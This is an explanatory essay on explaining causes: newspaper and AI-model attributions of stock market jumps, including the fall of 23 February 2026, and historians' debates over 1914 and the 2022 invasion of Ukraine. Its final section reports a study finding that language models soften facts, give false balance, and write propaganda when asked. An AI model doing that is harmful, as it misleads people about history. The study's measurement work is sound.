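| US trading days | Share with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Jumps of at least 2.5%, 1900–2023 | 17.4% |
| Jumps of at least 2.5%, 1980–2023 | 10.5% |
| Jumps of more than 2.5%, 1945–2019 | 9.6% |
| Moves of 2.0% to 2.5%, 1945–2019 | 17.2% |
| Small random sample of days without a jump | 43% |

The unexplained share of jumps fell from about 35% to 10% over the past 90 years in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Baker and colleagues attribute the improvement to better economic statistics, more open companies and more professional financial reporting. But the table counts only the explanations that journalists printed, which may be wrong, so the true share of moves that nobody understood at the time could be higher.

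### When the newspapers disagree

On 26 December 2018, the US market rose 5%. The Wall Street Journal reported that investors and traders "were left scratching their heads". The New York Times credited early reports of strong holiday shopping. The Los Angeles Times offered three explanations, including a late report that an American delegation would travel to China. An assistant that had found only the New York Times article would have had one explanation and no sign that anyone doubted it.

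Baker and colleagues measure this kind of doubt with a *clarity index*, which combines how often readers agreed on the reason for a jump, how confidently the journalists wrote, how easy the articles were to classify, and what share of readings found any explanation. The index has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one across US jumps. A jump after a surprise interest-rate cut in April 2001 scores 1.68. The rise of 26 December 2018, when leading newspapers contradicted one another, scores −0.03, which is about average for jumps since 1900.

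For market jumps since 1980, two readings of Wall Street Journal coverage assigned a jump to the same category 78% of the time. Across all readers and newspapers, agreement fell to 58%, compared with 19% for random assignment. Some of the disagreement comes from readers' mistakes, as the 78% shows, but much of the rest comes from newspapers explaining the same jump differently. Agreement across newspapers was higher, at 81%, on whether the cause was a government policy at all, so a broad explanation is safer than a detailed one.

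The same problem appears when two research teams explain the same days. Cutler and his co-authors assigned causes to the 50 largest US market moves between 1946 and 1987. Baker and colleagues' primary reasons matched those causes 80% of the time for jumps of above-average clarity, but only 38% of the time for the rest.

The timing of a market move is one clue to how clear its cause is. On 2 July 2009, the market dropped 2.5% at the open after an unexpectedly bad employment report, and almost nobody doubted the cause. Jumps with clearer causes tend to concentrate more of the day's movement in a single 15-minute interval. But clarity accounts for less than 4% of the variation in concentration, so a gradual fall may still have a well-understood cause. Causes are also less clear when markets are volatile, which is probably when most people ask for explanations.

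### Whether the printed reasons are true

Baker and colleagues tested the newspaper explanations against other records. Jumps that newspapers attributed to monetary policy were about 3.5 percentage points more likely on the day of a meeting of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates, or the day after, than on other days. Jumps attributed to elections also clustered around federal elections. This is reassuring, but the same pattern would appear if journalists blamed the central bank for any large move that happened to follow a meeting.

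Share prices in particular industries provide a harder test of a newspaper's explanation. If the market rose because a bank bailout had become more likely, bank shares should have risen by more than they usually do when the market rises. In the 38 cases where a newspaper's explanation implied a stronger reaction from banks, bank shares moved by an extra 0.8% for every 1% move in the market. The effect was 0.55% when the researchers pooled all the industries they could test. For aerospace, the effect was slightly in the opposite direction, perhaps because a war helps companies that make military aircraft and hurts those that sell to airlines.

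So newspaper explanations are informative on average, though Baker and colleagues say they cannot rule out some bias in coverage. The researchers also leave open whether the size of a jump matched the importance of the news. An assistant may therefore know why the market fell but not why it fell 3% rather than 1%.

### Predicting the reaction to company news

Anyone who explains a price move after seeing it can choose whichever news fits. In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) removed this advantage by giving language models what companies had told investors when reporting their profits and asking the models to predict how each share price would react. They ran the test live, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training.

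The test covered nearly 2,000 announcements in late 2025, according to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*. The best models explained about 17% of same-day moves. The traditional measure, the *earnings surprise* (the gap between a company's reported earnings per share and analysts' forecast), explains about 5%. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, close to 20% for the best systems and 8% for standard benchmarks.

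These percentages are *R-squared* values, the share of the variance in the moves that the predictions account for. An R-squared of 17% is a smaller improvement than it sounds. If share price reactions typically differ from the average by 8 percentage points, using the models' predictions instead of always guessing the average would cut the typical error to about 7.3 points.

An R-squared of 17% means that the models' predictions accounted for 17% of the variance in the moves, not that they correctly explained 17 moves in every 100. The remaining 83% may still have had causes, such as other news that reached investors on the same day, which a model that read only the company's statement could not have taken into account. Koijen and Levy cannot calculate the score that a perfect reader of these statements would reach, but they expect it to be far above 8%. A good prediction also does not prove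 a cause, because a phrase in the statement may predict a fall without having made investors sell.

The researchers raised the score to 17% by having the models build a rulebook from their past successes and failures. Another method, which refined the models' instructions, mainly corrected a bias in their predictions and explained little more of the variance. The models' predictions had been too optimistic when results were good. One lesson they wrote down was that record profits and 20% growth usually just meet the expectations already built into the price.

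A user who asks why a company's shares fell after record profits is probably comparing those profits with last year's, while investors were comparing them with what they had expected. An assistant should therefore check the profit forecasts before looking for more unusual explanations.

Koijen and Levy's test measures only the part of a share's move that the wider market doesn't explain, so it can't show how well models explain a fall in the whole market. In *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock*, Songrun He (2025) used a language model to explain sudden moves in the US market between 1997 and 2020. These included overnight moves in *futures*, contracts that let investors trade on a stock index's future level while the stock exchange is closed. For each move, the model Qwen3-235B received its direction and size and the headlines from the same 15 minutes. It had to identify the news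 that was likely to have caused the move, or report that none of it was a plausible cause.

The model linked more than 95% of the jumps to news. It attributed 33% to spillovers from foreign markets, about 20% to surprising US economic data and 16% to the earnings of very large companies. Policy and geopolitical tensions accounted for roughly 7% to 12% each.

The 95% covers only abrupt moves, and a slow slide over several hours might never qualify, so the figure does not show that a language model can explain nearly every bad day on the stock market. A 15-minute window can also contain hundreds of headlines, and a model told which way the market went may pick one that fits by chance. Songrun He checked the explanations by hand and found them highly plausible, but a wrong explanation can be plausible too. More convincing evidence is that 68% of the jumps the model attributed to economic data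 coincided with scheduled releases of major statistics. A stricter check would give the model headlines from a quiet 15-minute window, tell it that the market had jumped, and count how often it still gave a cause.

### The fall of 23 February 2026

On Monday 23 February 2026, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell 1.04%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 1.13%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.66%. By the evening, an assistant searching for the cause would have found four main candidates.

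The first was tariffs. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. He announced a 10% replacement tariff the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday.

Then, on Sunday, a little-known firm called Citrini Research published a long blog post set in June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers and consumer spending has collapsed. OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* quotes the post's opening, which calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

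Investors' existing positions were another possible cause, since hedge funds had been selling shares for weeks. Finally, some companies had news of their own. On Monday the AI company Anthropic published *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), a post about using its Claude models to update software written in COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. IBM's shares fell 13%.

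News reports ranked these causes differently. The agency report in CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) began with tariffs. Nazareth's Bloomberg report, *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*, began with AI. Baker and colleagues' readers would have put the two articles in different categories if they had used order of mention to choose the primary reason, even though each article mentioned both causes.

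#### Timing

The tariff increase and the Citrini post were both public before the stock exchange opened on Monday. If either had alarmed investors immediately, the market should have opened well down. Futures fell overnight but partly recovered, and *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose. By 12:35 it was down 78 points, according to CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors*. It closed down 72, so the full day's loss had built up within about three hours of the opening.

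This is weak evidence against both pieces of weekend news as causes, but it doesn't rule out either. Trump added to the tariff news on Monday morning by threatening countries that tried to reopen their trade deals. The Citrini post may have needed time to spread. Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, had never heard of Citrini before that day.

A delayed reaction also has a precedent. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses had circulated. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes this delay and warns that other important news arrived in those days too.

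Timing does rule out one explanation, Politico's report that Congress was unlikely to have the votes to extend the new tariffs beyond 150 days. The report came out late on Monday afternoon, and the loss had already happened by lunchtime.

At 12:56 Sosnick wrote that the Citrini post was "said to be" the proximate cause. He had read only news articles about the post, so an assistant should not count his article as independent evidence that the post was the cause.

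#### The pattern across shares

Different causes should hurt different companies. Tariffs should do the most harm to companies that import goods. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the same reasoning to news about AI agents. If the news changes what investors believe the agents can do, investors should reprice each company according to how much its revenues or costs depend on those abilities. Most of the figures below come from the closing report *Stock Market Update* (2026).

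| Shares | Change on 23 February | News with the closest link |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13.1% | Anthropic's COBOL post |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | −9.9% | Anthropic's new security tool |
| KKR (investment firm with stakes in software companies) | −8.9% | Fear of AI competition; Citrini |
| American Express | −7.2% | Citrini |
| Williams-Sonoma (home goods retailer) | −6.0% | Tariffs |
| Fund of software companies | −4.7% | Fear of AI competition |
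| Nike | −3.6% | Tariffs |
| S&P 500 | −1.0% | |
| Health care sector | +1.2% | |
| Consumer staples sector | +1.5% | |

A tariff on goods gives investors no obvious reason to sell American Express or software companies so heavily. The Citrini post does, since it lists American Express among the companies that AI agents would damage. The sectors that rose also fit this explanation, because AI seems unlikely to replace groceries or medicine. However, investors also tend to buy such shares whenever they are nervous.

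AI does not explain every move, however. The consumer discretionary sector, which includes retailers that import much of what they sell, fell 2.2%, twice as much as the information technology sector. Indexes of small and medium-sized companies fell 1.6% and 1.8%, so the selling extended well beyond the large firms in the headlines. A few moves were unrelated to either story. Airlines fell after a snowstorm cancelled thousands of flights, and the drugmaker Eli Lilly rose 4.9% because a rival's weight-loss drug had disappointed.

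The table also has a selection problem, because reporters chose most of these companies after seeing how far their shares had moved. Companies that Citrini named but whose shares barely changed would not have made the news. A fair test would compare every company in the post with similar companies that the post left out. An assistant with access to share prices could do this in a few minutes.

#### IBM

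There is much better evidence that IBM's fall had a separate trigger than that the Citrini report caused it. IBM fell nearly three times as far as the software fund, on the same day that Anthropic published a post about a business closely tied to IBM's computers. It was IBM's worst day since October 2000, and the timing would be a remarkable coincidence if the post had played no part. Some accounts still treated the fall as part of the Citrini story. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026), for instance, included IBM among the many stocks named in the report that had fallen sharply.

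IBM's shares had been falling before the post. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic continues to shake the market* (2026) puts the total loss for February at 27% by Monday's close, which implies that they were already down about 16% before that day. Investors' existing fears were therefore a background condition that helps explain why a blog post could do so much damage, while the post explains why IBM fell so much further than other software companies that Monday. The post carries a date but no time, so an assistant would still want to check that it appeared before the shares plunged.

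On the same day, Thomas (2026) argued in IBM's reply, *Lost in Translation*, that translating old code is very different from modernising the systems that run it. Even if Thomas is right and investors were wrong to sell, the post could still have caused the fall, because they only had to believe that it threatened IBM.

Separate news may also have moved CrowdStrike's shares. Wallstreetcn reports that cybersecurity shares were falling for a second trading day after Anthropic released a security tool. They began falling on Friday, before Citrini had published anything.

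#### The size of the fall

A fall of 1.04% is unremarkable. The S&P 500 had fallen 1.6% eleven days earlier, as Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. A 1.04% fall is also far below Baker and colleagues' threshold for a jump. They found no explanation for 17% of moves between 2.0% and 2.5%, and none for 43% of the ordinary days they sampled. The share of 1% falls with no explanation probably lies between these figures, although the sample of ordinary days was small. An assistant should therefore start with a substantial probability that the index's fall had no single identifiable cause.

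The starting probability for tariffs is harder to set because the older record was a poor guide by February 2026. Newspapers attributed only ten of the 1,179 US jumps between 1900 and 2023 to trade policy, and half of those came in 2018 and 2019. But the data end before April 2025, when Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs set off a worldwide market panic.

The choice of index also changes the question. Many headlines reported the Dow's fall of more than 800 points. The Dow contains only 30 companies and gives more weight to those with higher share prices, so IBM's loss of $34 a share lowered it considerably. IBM's loss therefore explains much of why the Dow fell more than the S&P 500, but little of why the S&P 500 fell.

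#### Investors' existing positions

Hedge funds are investment funds that often bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. By early February, their net holdings of software shares had fallen to a record low of 4.2%, from 7% at the start of the year, according to Fortune (2026). Hedgeweek reports that in the week to 19 February they sold shares worldwide at the fastest rate since April 2025. They sold shares in financial companies most and bought shares in health care and consumer staples companies. Monday's trading followed much the same pattern, which suggests some of it would have happened without the weekend's news.

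But these positions can't explain why the market fell on Monday rather than Friday. Hedge funds had been selling heavily by Thursday, yet the market rose on Friday after the Supreme Court's ruling. Their positions could have made the market more sensitive to bad news without determining when it fell. A Financial Times columnist, quoted in Semafor's *AI-fueled stock slide subsides* (2026), described the market as "looking for an excuse to fall". That may be true, but it is hard to test because almost any fall would seem to confirm it.

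#### What an assistant could have claimed that evening

The evidence supports stronger claims about particular companies than about the index. Each figure below is a judgement of the chance that a factor made the fall larger.

| Fall | Factor | Chance that it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Anthropic's COBOL post | 95% |
| S&P 500 | Fear of AI competition in general | 85% |
| S&P 500 | The Citrini post in particular | 65% |
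| S&P 500 | Tariff news | 60% |

As with the blackout, the chances for the S&P 500 don't have to add up to 100%. The Citrini post gets a lower figure than AI fears in general because those fears had been driving down software shares for weeks. The figure for tariffs could reasonably be lower. CBS News quoted an analyst, Adam Crisafulli, who said that tariffs "really aren't driving" the day's prices, although he thought the uncertainty was hurting investors' mood. He gave no evidence that tariffs mattered so little, and the losses among importers suggest that they mattered more.

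An assistant could also have said that AI fears were more likely than tariffs to be the main cause, because the heaviest selling was in companies that tariffs barely affect. But it would have had no basis for saying that AI caused two thirds of the fall and tariffs one third. Companies' index weights and price changes show exactly how much each one contributed to an index's fall, but not why investors sold its shares.

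On Tuesday the market recovered after Anthropic announced partnerships with software companies, and Semafor reported that traders had become more confident that AI would help such companies rather than replace them. This fits the view that fear of AI had driven Monday's selling. But Reuters' *US software stocks to keep rebounding, says Goldman Sachs prime brokerage note* (2026) reports that hedge funds had bet against software stocks that week as heavily as they ever had. Funds that make such bets must eventually buy the shares back, which can push prices up regardless of why they fell. An assistant answering the same question on Tuesday evening should therefore have raised its confidence in the AI explanation only slightly.

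## Explaining why a war began

An assistant explaining a fall in share prices can compare it with more than a thousand earlier ones, but the First World War happened only once. Historians still disagree about its causes after more than a century, even with far better records than any journalist has on the evening of a market fall. Only part of that disagreement comes from uncertainty about what happened, so an assistant that reports all of it as doubt will understate what historians know.

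Historians mostly agree on the sequence of events that led to the First World War. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. In early July Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever it did about Serbia, a promise known as the "blank cheque". Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a deliberately harsh ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on it on 28 July. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, calling up its whole army. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later, and Britain entered the war on 4 August after German troops invaded Belgium. Germany and Austria-Hungary were called the Central Powers, and France, Russia and Britain were called the Entente.

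### The war-guilt clause

In Article 231 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, Germany accepted responsibility for the victors' losses in a war imposed on them by the "aggression" of Germany and its allies. *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (Mulligan, 2016) explains that the American delegation inserted the article to give the claim for reparations a legal basis. The German foreign minister, Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, denounced it as the "war guilt clause", which turned a question of legal liability into one of national honour. From then on, anyone who explained the war also seemed to be judging whether Germany deserved its punishment.

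Governments supplied most of the evidence. In the 1920s the German Foreign Office published more than forty volumes of diplomatic documents. The editors left out some of the Kaiser's revealing marginal notes and falsified other papers. Britain, France, Austria and the Soviet Union also published collections for their own political purposes. According to Mulligan, these volumes influenced which causes historians considered. The German series began in the 1870s, which encouraged readers to look for origins decades before 1914. Nearly all the papers came from foreign ministries, so historians paid less attention to generals and business interests. An assistant can also overlook causes when one kind of source dominates its search results.

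Three American historians studied this material and reached different verdicts. According to The New York Review of Books, Bernadotte Schmitt mostly blamed Germany, Harry Elmer Barnes mostly blamed the Entente, and Sidney Fay seemed impartial. In *The Origins of the World War (excerpts)*, Fay argues that no great power wanted a European war. He holds Austria-Hungary more responsible than any other power for the war's immediate origin, because its foreign minister wrote the ultimatum hoping that Serbia would reject it. In his account, Germany had not plotted a war and tried too late to prevent one, and Russia's general mobilisation finally made it inevitable. Fay calls the Versailles verdict "historically unsound" but declines to rank the countries by any precise formula.

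The German government helped pay for Barnes's research and bought hundreds of copies of Fay's book to give away at its embassies. The purchase isn't evidence against Fay, since the government would have welcomed his conclusion whether or not it was true. There is more reason to be cautious about Barnes, because he received the money before he finished his research, though that doesn't refute him. Schmitt supplemented the documents by interviewing many of the chief actors, as a review in VQR notes, but those men had reputations to protect.

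In 1929 Schmitt reviewed four books on the origins of the First World War and found it "somewhat melancholy" that four fair-minded men could not agree even on the facts. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues quote his remark in *New Light on 1914?* (2017) and consider it still true.

Fay's reputation was the highest of the three until the Second World War, after which opinion shifted towards blaming Germany. Mulligan connects the renewed interest in Germany's role with the Third Reich, whose aggression made people re-examine how German domestic politics had led to earlier wars. But Hitler's war is only indirect evidence about 1914. It makes German aggression in the earlier war more likely if the same institutions or ambitions contributed to both, which historians still had to show.

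### Fischer and Clark

In *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961), the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that German elites had planned a war of aggression since a meeting between the Kaiser and his military chiefs in December 1912, hoping to escape diplomatic isolation and demands for reform. He had access to German records that his predecessors knew only from edited selections. Most earlier historians had asked how governments reacted to one another, but Fischer asked what German elites wanted at home and how foreign conquest might help them get it.

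Some of his evidence was weaker than it looked. A programme of conquests that the German chancellor's office drew up in September 1914 shows what the government wanted once it was fighting, but it may have acquired those aims after the war began. Critics led by Gerhard Ritter, a conservative historian who had fought in the war, also disputed how to read the sources. The Kaiser's belligerent marginal notes could reflect a plan or only his temper. No direct evidence shows that military leaders saw the 1912 meeting as a decision to go to war.

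By the 1980s, according to Mombauer's *Guilt or Responsibility?*, few historians accepted that Germany had started a premeditated war, but most thought it bore more responsibility than the other great powers. Even Fischer had not held Germany solely responsible.

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), which draws on sources in many languages, starts in Belgrade with the murder of the Serbian king in 1903. One of the chief conspirators later helped plan the killing of Franz Ferdinand. Clark asked how the war came about rather than why, a question that draws attention to how one government's decision changed the choices open to the next. He found leaders in every capital who were prepared to risk war.

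Clark's critics objected mainly to what he left out. Mombauer notes that his book cites little of the evidence of German scheming that Fischer's followers rely on. Gerd Krumeich, a German historian of the war, thought Clark defended the Germans and Austrians too much. Clark rejects the search for a guilty party, but critics saw a ranking of responsibility in his book because he judges Serbia and the Entente harshly.

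Many German readers took the book as an acquittal, although Clark had written that he did not want to minimise Austrian and German belligerence. In a January 2014 poll by the magazine *Stern*, 19% of Germans held their country mainly responsible for the war and 58% blamed every country that took part. An assistant should therefore be careful when it reports that a new book has "overturned" the old view. The evidence Clark added about Serbia, Russia and France did not erase the evidence about Berlin.

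### What most historians accept

Mombauer finds broad agreement on several points. War was not inevitable, even after the assassination. It resulted from choices that particular people made in July 1914, and alliances, arms races and imperial rivalry did not determine those choices. Nobody in power wanted a world war lasting years. No state was solely to blame, and several governments refused to step back when they could have.

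*The Causes of the First World War* (Mombauer, 2024) still describes the war's origins as contested. The American historian Paul Schroeder accepts that the Central Powers started the crisis, and reports that most scholars trace the war mainly to Germany's drive for world power. But in *Prudence vs Recklessness* (2025), he defends the minority view that the rules and restraints keeping the peace had broken down by 1914 and that a general war was highly likely sooner or later.

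### Four kinds of disagreement

Some of the remaining disputes are about facts. On 24 and 25 July Russia's leaders approved a partial mobilisation, aimed at Austria-Hungary but not Germany. Sean McMeekin, a historian who gives Russia the main responsibility, argues that no workable plan for this existed and that the announcement was a smokescreen. Krumeich thinks it was a real attempt to apply pressure while talks continued. Russian war plans and railway orders are evidence on this question, so an assistant can weigh them and give a probability for each view.

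Other historians agree on the facts but give them different weights. Thomas Nipperdey thought the Russian mobilisation was as decisive as the blank cheque, while Heinrich August Winkler assigned Germany the "main guilt". They differ partly about counterfactuals. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of a general war that summer at 20% without the blank cheque and 50% without the Russian mobilisation. By those figures, the blank cheque made the larger difference. Someone else could accept both figures and still call the mobilisation more decisive, because it came later and removed one of the last chances to avoid war. These two people would disagree about what "decisive" should mean, which probabilities can't settle.

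Historians may also have different contrasts in mind. Asking who turned an assassination into an international crisis leads to Vienna and Berlin, but Schroeder wants to know why nothing stopped them. He points out that the great powers did nothing to organise mediation for twenty-five days after the murder, and traces their indifference to a quarter-century of imperial competition. Both answers can be true, so it makes no sense to give one 60% and the other 40%. Schroeder and the majority do disagree about whether the Central Powers still had peaceful alternatives in 1914, and that question allows a probability.

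Explaining why a war began can also involve judging moral responsibility. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement because it expected Russia to become too strong, whereas France and Russia would have preferred to leave things as they were. Marc Trachtenberg sees similar thinking about preventive war in all three countries. Evidence bears on this disagreement because it is about what leaders wanted. But Jervis then asks whether a country with reasonable fears, which could protect its legitimate interests only through bloodshed, would be guilty as well as responsible, and two people who agree about every document could still answer that question differently.

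| What historians disagree about | Example from 1914 | Can a probability express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Could Russia mobilise only part of its army? | Yes |
| Weight of agreed factors | Did the blank cheque matter more than Russia's mobilisation? | Partly: it can express the chance of war without each, but not the meaning of "matter more" |
| Contrast | Who began the crisis, or why did nobody stop it? | No, because these are separate questions |
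| Moral responsibility | Did fear of a stronger Russia excuse Germany? | No, because the answer depends on a moral standard |

The statement "There is a 65% chance that Germany was to blame" combines all four and can't be right or wrong. An assistant could instead say that Germany very probably knew it was risking a European war, that historians differ over how much its promise mattered compared with Russia's mobilisation, and that anyone who thinks a state must restrain its ally will hold Germany responsible. It should also distinguish the share of historians who hold a view from the chance that the view is true. Agreement among most historians is good evidence about facts but weaker evidence about blame.

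### Laws, reasons and accidents

Philosophers have disagreed about what a historical explanation should contain, and their theories help explain why historians weigh the same facts differently. In 1942 Carl Hempel argued that history explains events the same way physics does. In his example, a car radiator cracks on a cold night. The explanation combines the conditions, such as a radiator full of water and a temperature below freezing, with general laws about how water behaves when it freezes. Philosophers call these laws *covering laws* because they cover the particular case. Someone who knew the conditions and the laws the evening before could have predicted the crack.

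We have no such law for 1914. "States that fear decline attack their rivals" is false as it stands, since the crises of 1905 to 1913 passed without a general war. Hempel accepted that historians usually offer only an *explanation sketch*, with laws that are vague or merely probable. His idea is still useful in this weaker form, because an assistant that knows how often similar crises ended in war can use that rate as a starting probability.

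William Dray replied in 1957 that a law precise enough to be true would have so many conditions that it would fit only one case. He thought historians explain an action by reconstructing the agent's beliefs and aims until the action appears as the thing to have done. King George V gave this kind of explanation when he asked the American ambassador, "My God, Mr Page, what else could we do?" Mombauer quotes the remark and observes that nearly every government in 1914 felt it had only one way to act.

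Hempel objected that showing an action was reasonable does not show why the agent did it. A minister may have a good strategic argument for war and still act out of wounded pride. So when an assistant explains a war by a leader's reasons, it needs evidence that the leader had those reasons and acted on them. If it calls the decision reasonable, it must also make clear that it means reasonable given what the leader believed and wanted, or readers will mistake the explanation for a defence of the decision.

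E. H. Carr argues in *What Is History?* (1961) that a historian's main task is to rank causes by importance. In his example, Jones is driving home drunk from a party in a car with faulty brakes. At a blind corner he kills Robinson, who was crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Robinson would have lived if he had not been a smoker, but Carr dismisses smoking as an accidental cause because he thinks the important causes are those that apply to other cases. Reducing drunk driving or improving brakes would prevent other road deaths, but reducing smoking would not.

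The assassination in Sarajevo should rank low as a cause by Carr's test, since Princip's success depended on luck and teaches little about other wars. Many recent historians rank it high because they want to know why war came in that particular summer. The ranking depends on what the explanation is for, so evidence alone often can't settle a dispute about how much a cause mattered. In *Scholars in Arms*, Mombauer recalls that Carr also advised readers to study the historian. An assistant should therefore mention who paid for research or what its author had at stake, if that could have affected the conclusion.

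### The case for and against "what if"

Carr called counterfactual history a parlour game, and many historians share his suspicion. Nobody can check what would have happened, and writers tend to imagine the outcome they would have liked. Uncertainty also compounds with each step, so if a story needs four steps and each is 80% likely given those before it, the whole story has only a 41% chance of being right. Mombauer considers such speculation outside the historian's job, but accepts that it shows how much depended on chance and choice.

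Counterfactuals are hard to give up because every claim about a necessary cause contains one. Fay uses two in judging Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary. If Grey had warned Germany early that Britain would fight, Berlin would probably have restrained Vienna. If he had instead told France and Russia that Britain would stay neutral, Russia would probably have hesitated to mobilise. Fay concludes that either warning could probably have prevented the war. He explains that Grey gave neither because the Cabinet was divided and Grey did not want to endanger Britain's friendships with France and Russia.

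A counterfactual is more informative when it changes one thing that the people involved could have done differently and covers only the short-term effects. The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed tests of this kind in 1996. "What if Berlin had refused the blank cheque?" meets both conditions, because a few men made that decision and Vienna would have had to respond within days. "What if Germany had never become one country?" changes too much for any estimate to be meaningful. Even for the better question, an assistant should give a rough range. It should also say whether the estimate is for this war in 1914 or any great-power war in that decade, because another trigger might have started a war two years later.

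### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. A small group in Moscow made the decision, and its records are closed, so historians lack the documents that would show when President Vladimir Putin decided to invade and what he expected to gain. More of their disagreement is therefore about facts than in the debate about 1914, where historians mostly share the same documents.

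The political scientist John Mearsheimer is the best-known defender of the view that NATO enlargement caused Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He argues that great powers do not tolerate a rival's military alliance on their borders, whatever the alliance intends. At a summit in Bucharest in 2008, NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members, and Russian leaders called this a direct threat. After 2014, Western countries armed and trained Ukraine's forces. In December 2021, Russia demanded a written guarantee against further enlargement, NATO refused, and Russia then invaded. Mearsheimer adds that Russia probably did not aim to conquer Ukraine, because its force of fewer than 200,000 soldiers was too small to take and hold the whole country.

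There is good evidence that Russia's objection to NATO was sincere. William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, had no motive to invent an excuse for Russia, and he reported in 2008 that practically everyone he spoke to in the Russian elite saw Ukrainian membership as a challenge to Russia's interests.

The evidence against the explanation suggests that this objection was not enough to cause the war. Ukraine was non-aligned by law when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and in early 2022 it had no date or formal plan for joining NATO. Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined in 2023, and Russia did not attack it. Mearsheimer's supporters can plausibly answer that Ukraine matters more to Russia than Finland does, but they then need to explain why.

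Historians such as Timothy Snyder explain Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a colonial war, in which an empire denies that its neighbour is a real nation and so sees nothing wrong in taking it. In July 2021 Putin published an essay describing Russians and Ukrainians as one people. Three days before the invasion he said that Bolshevik Russia had created modern Ukraine. Russian troops tried to take Kyiv, and in September 2022 Russia declared four more Ukrainian regions its own, which was not necessary to keep Ukraine neutral.

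Putin had been in power since 2000 and signed a border treaty with Ukraine in 2003, so a long-held belief in Russia's right to the country can't by itself explain why he invaded in 2022. Ukrainian neutrality was a central subject of the peace talks in March and April 2022, which fits the NATO explanation better. But Russia also wanted strict limits on Ukraine's army, and these would have made a later conquest easier.

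Both sides quote Putin's speeches, which contain both arguments. Putin had reason to make both whether or not either motivated him, so the speeches are not strong evidence for one explanation over the other. The two explanations may also be parts of one cause, if Putin feared Ukraine joining NATO because membership would put the country permanently beyond Russian control.

An assistant can say with high confidence that Russian leaders objected to Ukraine joining NATO, and that Putin rejected the idea of a Ukraine fully independent of Russia. It should be much less sure what would have happened if NATO had ruled out Ukrainian membership in January 2022. It might defensibly estimate a 40% to 80% chance that Russia would still have invaded. That range is a judgement, and records of Putin's private discussions in 2021 could narrow it a great deal.

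Even if a sincere fear of NATO caused the invasion, that would not make it lawful or right. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and on 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore the invasion as aggression. Mearsheimer wrote that month that Putin had started the war and was responsible for how Russia fought it, but that the West was principally responsible for the crisis behind it. An assistant should report both parts of this view, because the second alone would turn his causal argument into an excuse. It also shouldn't omit the NATO argument for fear of seeming to excuse Russia, since that would leave out a cause that may have mattered.

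### How language models handle contested history

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models repeat distorted accounts of the past. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, contains 500 events from 45 countries and regions. Each event has two short reference accounts, one based on mainstream scholarship and one on a distortion that a government or political movement has promoted. For instance, a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals in 1957 and contaminated villages, but Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

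The researchers turned each event into 11 requests, such as a plain question, a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. They gave all 5,500 requests to five small and medium-sized models. Three other models judged, by majority vote, whether each answer was closer to the factual account than to the distorted one. When the request was neutral, the share of answers that failed this test ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. When the request explicitly asked for the distorted version, the share ranged from 80.7% to 96.9%.

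Under neutral requests, models rarely endorsed the false version outright, doing so in 0.8% to 4.2% of failed answers. More often they softened or left out the worst facts, or treated both versions as equally valid (false balance). Omission made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, and false balance made up 44.7% of Grok-3-mini's. Failure rates were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and among the lowest for fact checks and textbook passages. A short answer to "why did this happen?" may carry the same risk, because it has to leave something out and unpleasant facts are easy to soften.

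The figures are approximate. One judge failed 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another failed 28%. On a sample of 30 answers, the judges' majority matched the majority of five human raters 86% of the time. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that no professional historian took part, that their choice of events and sources may be biased, and that most of the sources were in English or came from Western scholarship. They also warn that judges may react to wording rather than meaning. The high rates under explicit requests show that the models will write propaganda when asked, but they are weak evidence of what the models tell someone who sincerely wants to know why an event happened.

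HistoricalMisinfo suits events whose basic facts scholars have settled. It would be a poor test for the origins of the First World War, because nobody could write a single factual account to mark answers against. Fay was a "revisionist" in the ordinary scholarly sense, meaning that he revised an accepted view in light of new documents. A model that presented his conclusions alongside Schmitt's would not create false balance.

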